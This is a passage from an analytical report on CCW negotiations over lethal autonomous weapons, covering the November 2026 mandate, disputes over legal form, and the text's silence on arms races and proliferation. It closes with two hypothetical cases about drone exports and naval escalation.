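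France told the committee that the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but that France would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. Germany spoke of "advancing and deepening our collective work on a meaningful instrument" and did not use the word "negotiate". Although Germany had joined the 42, its statement was hardly more demanding than Britain's. Ireland and Norway were much blunter. Ireland said that simply renewing the GGE's mandate was no longer appropriate, and Norway asked for a mandate to negotiate, with a binding instrument as an aim.

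Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had meanwhile submitted a joint paper that set out options for next steps within the CCW without committing them to any one. Delegates commented on at least two of these options. Brazil rejected continuing the GGE's discussions as before, and Panama was interested in using Article 8 of the convention. Article 8 allows a majority of the parties to call a conference on a new protocol, so one objection could not prevent the conference.

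The sponsors disagreed with one another. Belgium soon joined the seven states asking for a protocol within a year, while Singapore warned the committee against a "premature" treaty. France and Germany saw a list of options as a way to keep both sides talking.

On 29 October, the General Assembly's disarmament committee in New York voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations, 日本時事新聞 reports. A year earlier, the General Assembly had asked them only to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against the 2026 text, and China abstained. Britain and Australia did not join the United States, their co-sponsor on the draft articles, in voting against it.

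### The compromise of November 2026

The Review Conference opened on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November. States arrived with incompatible plans. The table compares those plans with the outcome, based on the account in 日本時事新聞.

| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (4 November) | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report to the 2031 Review Conference | 10 a year |
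| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama (13 November) | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Another proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided nature | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

Under the adopted mandate, the GGE will "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that specifies how IHL applies to LAWS and how states should implement it. The group will consider whether IHL needs codifying or developing. It must also recommend a legal form in its report, including whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The first session runs from 1 to 5 March 2027.

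The new mandate requires the GGE to write an instrument, whereas from 2024 to 2026 it could only formulate elements of one. The parties also formally endorsed the September elements, as the GGE had recommended. But they did not agree to negotiate, and Russia was one obstacle. According to the Swissinfo report reproduced by Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, the United States also opposed a specific mandate for binding rules.

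The mandate looked like an achievement compared with the rest of the conference. The parties could not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, dropped part of the final declaration, and never formally reviewed how the convention was working. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that negotiators insisted the deal was better than nothing.

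The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. In a statement on 21 November, it regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and repeated its call for a treaty banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. It had argued in September that states should settle unresolved questions during negotiations rather than use them as a reason for delay.

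### The case for leaving the legal form open

The United States argues, partly on practical grounds, that states can apply a non-binding document at once and revise it as technology and military practice change. It also maintained that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

Singapore's argument is harder for supporters of a treaty to dismiss. Singapore told the preparatory committee that it also wanted binding rules, but that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing and using LAWS stayed out. The October vote suggests that several of them would stay out, which could leave Britain or France bound by limits that Russia had not accepted.

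However, joining is optional, so a state that dislikes a protocol need not block it. The protocol on blinding lasers had 111 parties in May 2026, fewer than the convention itself. A treaty without every major power could still govern how its members test and use these weapons. The reason Singapore has given for still trying to bring those powers in weakens with each year they show no interest in a binding text.

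States can also start negotiating before they settle the form of an agreement, and neither Norway nor Switzerland saw that open question as a reason to wait. Norway proposed a mandate that would allow for prohibitions, regulations and non-binding guidelines, and Switzerland was open to combining binding and political commitments.

But the text has already lost the commitment on manufacturing and stockpiling because its form was left open. Delegations could not choose between "shall" and "should" without knowing what kind of document they were writing. The GGE will face the same problem in more paragraphs from March 2027, since it now has to draft a complete instrument.

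The GGE must also agree by consensus on its recommendation about legal form. In September Russia told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that the GGE should remain "a forum for discussions". Türkiye had said days earlier that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. If either state holds to its position in 2028, the GGE will not be able to recommend a protocol.

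## Why do their proposals say so little about arms races, stability and proliferation?

Law other than IHL mostly governs how many weapons a government may build, who may buy them and when a state may go to war. A text that draws its rules from IHL will therefore omit arms races, stability and proliferation unless someone adds them. In 2019 the parties to the CCW adopted one principle that mentions proliferation, and until September 2026 the GGE's draft contained one clause on transfers.

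### One principle and one clause

The GGE's early agenda was broader than the text it produced. Digital Watch lists options for addressing "humanitarian and international security challenges" among the group's topics. Under one of the eleven guiding principles of 2019, a government that develops or acquires an autonomous weapon should consider the risk of proliferation and the risk that terrorist groups will acquire it, as well as its physical security and its protection against hacking. Britain, France, Germany and Australia all joined that consensus. But a government can comply with the principle by considering who might end up with its drones, even if it then sells them anyway.

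The three-year mandate of 2023 no longer mentioned security challenges. The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft does not contain the words "proliferation", "terrorist", "arms race" or "stability". Its only provision on transfers is a commitment not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons with no lawful use. States could keep, acquire or transfer a minimum number of these weapons for training and developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them afterwards.

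This clause would have kept illegal weapons off the market without affecting the trade in lawful ones. It would have stopped few sales, because almost all weapons have some lawful use. In den Bosch deleted it on 3 September 2026 because of the dispute over "shall" and "should".

According to a United Nations transcript of that day's meeting, Armenia would have liked the text to go further than the deleted clause and address transfers of autonomous military technology in general, including the risk of diversion (weapons reaching someone other than the authorised buyer). Britain called the new draft clearer and more concise, France could accept it, and Australia was broadly supportive. None of the three mentioned the deleted clause in those reactions.

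The following week, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France told the preparatory committee what the adopted report still lacked. France named only the rules on legal reviews and mission changes, and technical details of testing and accountability in practice. Germany said the report lacked "certain additional elements" but did not name them. Neither France, Germany nor Britain brought up transfers, arms races or stability.

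The four governments did not mention the subject in these statements, but that does not mean they refused to discuss it. They may have objected in private, since delegations negotiated the most disputed paragraphs in informal meetings. In den Bosch did not name the delegations that had rejected "shall".

The final text also lost its references to design and development, and its scope shrank from international law as a whole to IHL, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Arms races take place mostly in laboratories and factories, before any army uses the weapons, so rules on use can do little about them.

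### The case for a wider text

In 2023 Pakistan told the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, that autonomous weapons threaten stability. Its delegate warned of a new arms race in which "algorithms will be in the driving seat". The delegate argued that weapons acting without human control make accidents and miscalculations more likely, and so lower the threshold for using force in a crisis, and that they can also heighten nuclear risks. If nobody dealt with these dangers, the delegate said, states on the weaker side of an existing imbalance would have to defend themselves with whatever they had. This last point sounds like a warning about Pakistan's own plans, and it also fairly describes how arms races start.

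Pakistan complained that the CCW talks covered only LAWS, centred on IHL, and left out the effects of military AI on regional and global stability. It wanted a CCW protocol with prohibitions and regulations, but proposed that the Conference on Disarmament, rather than the CCW, take up stability as a separate agenda item. The Conference, a 65-member negotiating body in Geneva, also works by consensus and has not produced a treaty since 1996.

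Pakistan has since supported the IHL-based draft, so it evidently did not think the silence on stability was a reason to reject it. It was one of the 42 states that said they were ready to negotiate in September 2025, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, and it joined France and Germany again in a similar statement on 31 August 2026. A United Nations transcript of the March 2026 session shows that Pakistan's delegate was mainly worried about losing the text, and recalled a late night in 2023 when delegates had deleted almost everything from that year's report.

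In a 2025 General Assembly resolution, quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), states expressed concern about "the risk of an emerging arms race", miscalculation, escalation, and proliferation to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors". The Assembly adopted the non-binding resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports 152 votes in favour of the first such resolution, in 2023, and 166 for the second.

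Britain, France, Germany and Australia voted for the 2023 and 2024 UN General Assembly resolutions, and the 2023 text already mentioned an arms race and non-state actors. They therefore endorsed these concerns, but doing so there created no obligations. Stop Killer Robots did not list any of them as a co-sponsor in 2025.

The resolutions also created places to discuss these matters outside the CCW. The 2023 resolution led to a conference in Vienna in 2024, according to RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. The next resolution mandated talks in New York open to all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Ninety-six states attended the talks in May 2025. Dawn reported at the time that the agenda would include issues the CCW did not cover, among them the use of autonomous weapons by non-state actors. These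 weapons were already spreading, and the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, had tracked about 200 autonomous systems deployed in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa. But the 2025 resolution only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" and did not order another round of talks.

Britain helped to lead a joint statement at the New York talks that called the CCW the international community's "best opportunity" for progress. The campaign group Article 36 believes the statement was meant to stop states from discussing the issue outside Geneva, but it is inferring a motive. If it is right, Britain's position is hard to defend, because Britain would be leaving proliferation to other forums while discouraging states from discussing it there. Eight months before the talks, the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had told the General Assembly that the framework of arms control and counter-proliferation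 was beginning to fall away.

### Three reasons for a narrow text

One possible reason is the purpose of the CCW, the convention under which the talks are held. On 31 August 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, Britain told the GGE that "the importance and primacy of international humanitarian law" united all delegations. Britain considered the CCW the right forum because the convention ties the talks to the law of armed conflict. India (2025), explaining its vote on that year's resolution, likewise said that the CCW was the place to balance military necessity against humanitarian imperatives. Belgium told the GGE in March 2026 that the convention's aim was to help codify and develop the law of armed conflict. None of the three said that this purpose rules out provisions on proliferation, so this explanation is an inference.

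The inference is only partly sound. In the CCW's preamble, the parties say they want to contribute to ending the arms race. They also hope that limits on the use of certain weapons will help the "main talks on disarmament" to end the production, stockpiling and proliferation of those weapons. So the drafters in 1980 cared about proliferation but expected other negotiators to deal with it.

Later protocols went further by restricting transfers. Parties to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers may not transfer such lasers to anyone. Parties to the 1996 protocol on mines may not transfer any mine, even a lawful one, except to a state or an authorised state agency. Under its mandate, the GGE had to take existing protocols into account, so a clause on transfers would not have been unusual.

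The need for consensus is a bigger reason, because governments with very different views on autonomous weapons were all protecting their access to the technology. The African parties to the CCW said on 31 August that the measures should not "constrain the lawful development, acquisition and use" of technologies that states need for their defence. India told the preparatory committee that a future framework should not impede legitimate research. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on 4 September on the understanding that nothing in the report would affect legitimate research, development and industrial activity.

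Although Pakistan worries about arms races, it might also have objected to a strong counter-proliferation clause and withheld its support for the text. In its 2023 statement, it wanted states to regulate dual-use technology within the UN, and it defended the right to peaceful uses of technology without "undue restrictions".

Belgium warned in March that too much politics would make the technical discussions "grind to a halt" and that too little might turn the GGE into a "debating club". France said on 3 September that the text was not a treaty and that states could refine it later. Both arguments were about the talks as a whole, not proliferation in particular. Some of those who wanted to go beyond IHL also had other priorities. The Holy See, for example, asked on ethical grounds for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

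The remaining reason is that other forums exist. Britain, France, Germany and Australia all belong to the Arms Trade Treaty and to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls. They have also endorsed a voluntary declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. It covers matters such as legal review, training, testing and the ability to switch systems off, but does not limit the sale or number of these systems.

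Britain and France care about stability in nuclear matters. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), which it delivered for itself, Britain and the United States, describes an approach to nuclear disarmament "based on maintaining stability". Both governments may think that stability should be dealt with in nuclear talks and proliferation through export controls. That would explain their silence on these subjects in the GGE, but they did not give this reason in their statements on the September text.

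### A lawful swarm for an unstable region

Suppose a company sells an army two hundred small drones that search for armoured vehicles together and divide the targets among themselves. In trials they rarely mistake a lorry for a tank, and the army can confine them to open country for an hour at a time. The seller's government finds nothing unlawful about the weapon. But the buyer has a border dispute with its neighbour, and it supports a militia that wants some of the drones.

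The deleted clause would not have prevented this sale, because the army can use the swarm lawfully. Other rules do apply:

- A party to the Arms Trade Treaty must assess whether the weapons would undermine peace and security, or whether someone could use them to commit serious violations of IHL. It must refuse the export if the risk is overriding, and it must take steps against diversion.
- Members of the European Union, including France and Germany, must consider regional stability under their common export rules. They must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer would use the weapons aggressively against another country.
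- If the militia is a terrorist group, a binding Security Council resolution from 2001 requires states to cut off its supply of weapons.

These rules have gaps. The United States, Russia, India and Pakistan are not parties to the Arms Trade Treaty. The treaty covers combat aircraft and missiles, but a government could argue that a small, short-range drone is neither. Each exporting government also judges the risk for itself, often with a contract at stake.

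All four of those states are parties to the CCW, so a new CCW protocol could reach exporters that the Arms Trade Treaty does not. Its drafters could borrow from the mines protocol and prohibit all transfers of autonomous weapons to non-state recipients, and also to states that do not agree to follow the new protocol's rules on control and testing. The first rule would make it illegal for the buyer to pass drones to the militia if the buyer had joined the protocol, and the second would give buyers a reason to join.

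But an exporter outside the protocol could take the order instead. A rule against selling to unstable regions would be even harder to agree on, since governments in those regions have a right to defend themselves and could block the text. No transfer rule would stop an armed group from building a crude swarm out of commercial drones and free software.

### Two navies whose boats fire back

Suppose two rival navies patrol a disputed strait with uncrewed boats. Each navy allows its boats to fire without approval if their sensors detect an attack. One boat swerves to avoid driftwood and happens to point its targeting radar at a boat from the other navy. The second boat's software classifies this as an attack, and the boat opens fire. Other boats join in, and within a minute a missile has sunk a crewed frigate, before ministers in either capital have heard about the fighting.

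Each of these strikes might comply with IHL, because the targets were warships and no civilians were nearby. The UN Charter governs whether either side was entitled to start shooting. It prohibits force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and both governments would claim self-defence. Some rivals also have hotlines or agreements to prevent incidents at sea, such as the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, but these depend on people having time to talk before anyone fires.

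Some of the GGE's provisions would help, although they are meant to protect civilians. Under the December 2025 draft's limit on the number of strikes, a navy might allow each boat one shot, which would slow the exchange. The draft also mentioned self-deactivation mechanisms, which would be more useful here than a manual switch because a human could hardly switch off a fleet within a minute.

Even a rule that a human must approve changes to the mission might not help. On 4 September Türkiye said it understood a clause on mission parameters to allow autonomous functions that a human had authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". A navy could describe firing back as self-protection.

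A clause written for this case might require a human decision before an autonomous weapon fires on another state's forces outside an existing armed conflict. This would address the danger directly, but it would fit poorly in the CCW, because the convention applies to armed conflicts and here the first shot would start one. Both rivals would also have to accept the clause and trust each other to follow it, because a boat that waits for permission may lose to one that does not. Two navies could more easily settle such details between themselves, for example by agreeing to keep their boats a fixed distance apart.

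The CCW could still help its parties learn about each other's practice. In September 2026 the United States proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they carry out their IHL obligations when using LAWS, calling this a "confidence building and transparency measure". If the exchanges also covered when a boat may fire back, each navy would know which manoeuvres to avoid near the other's boats. However, the proposal covers only IHL, and navies rarely tell rivals what would make them fire.
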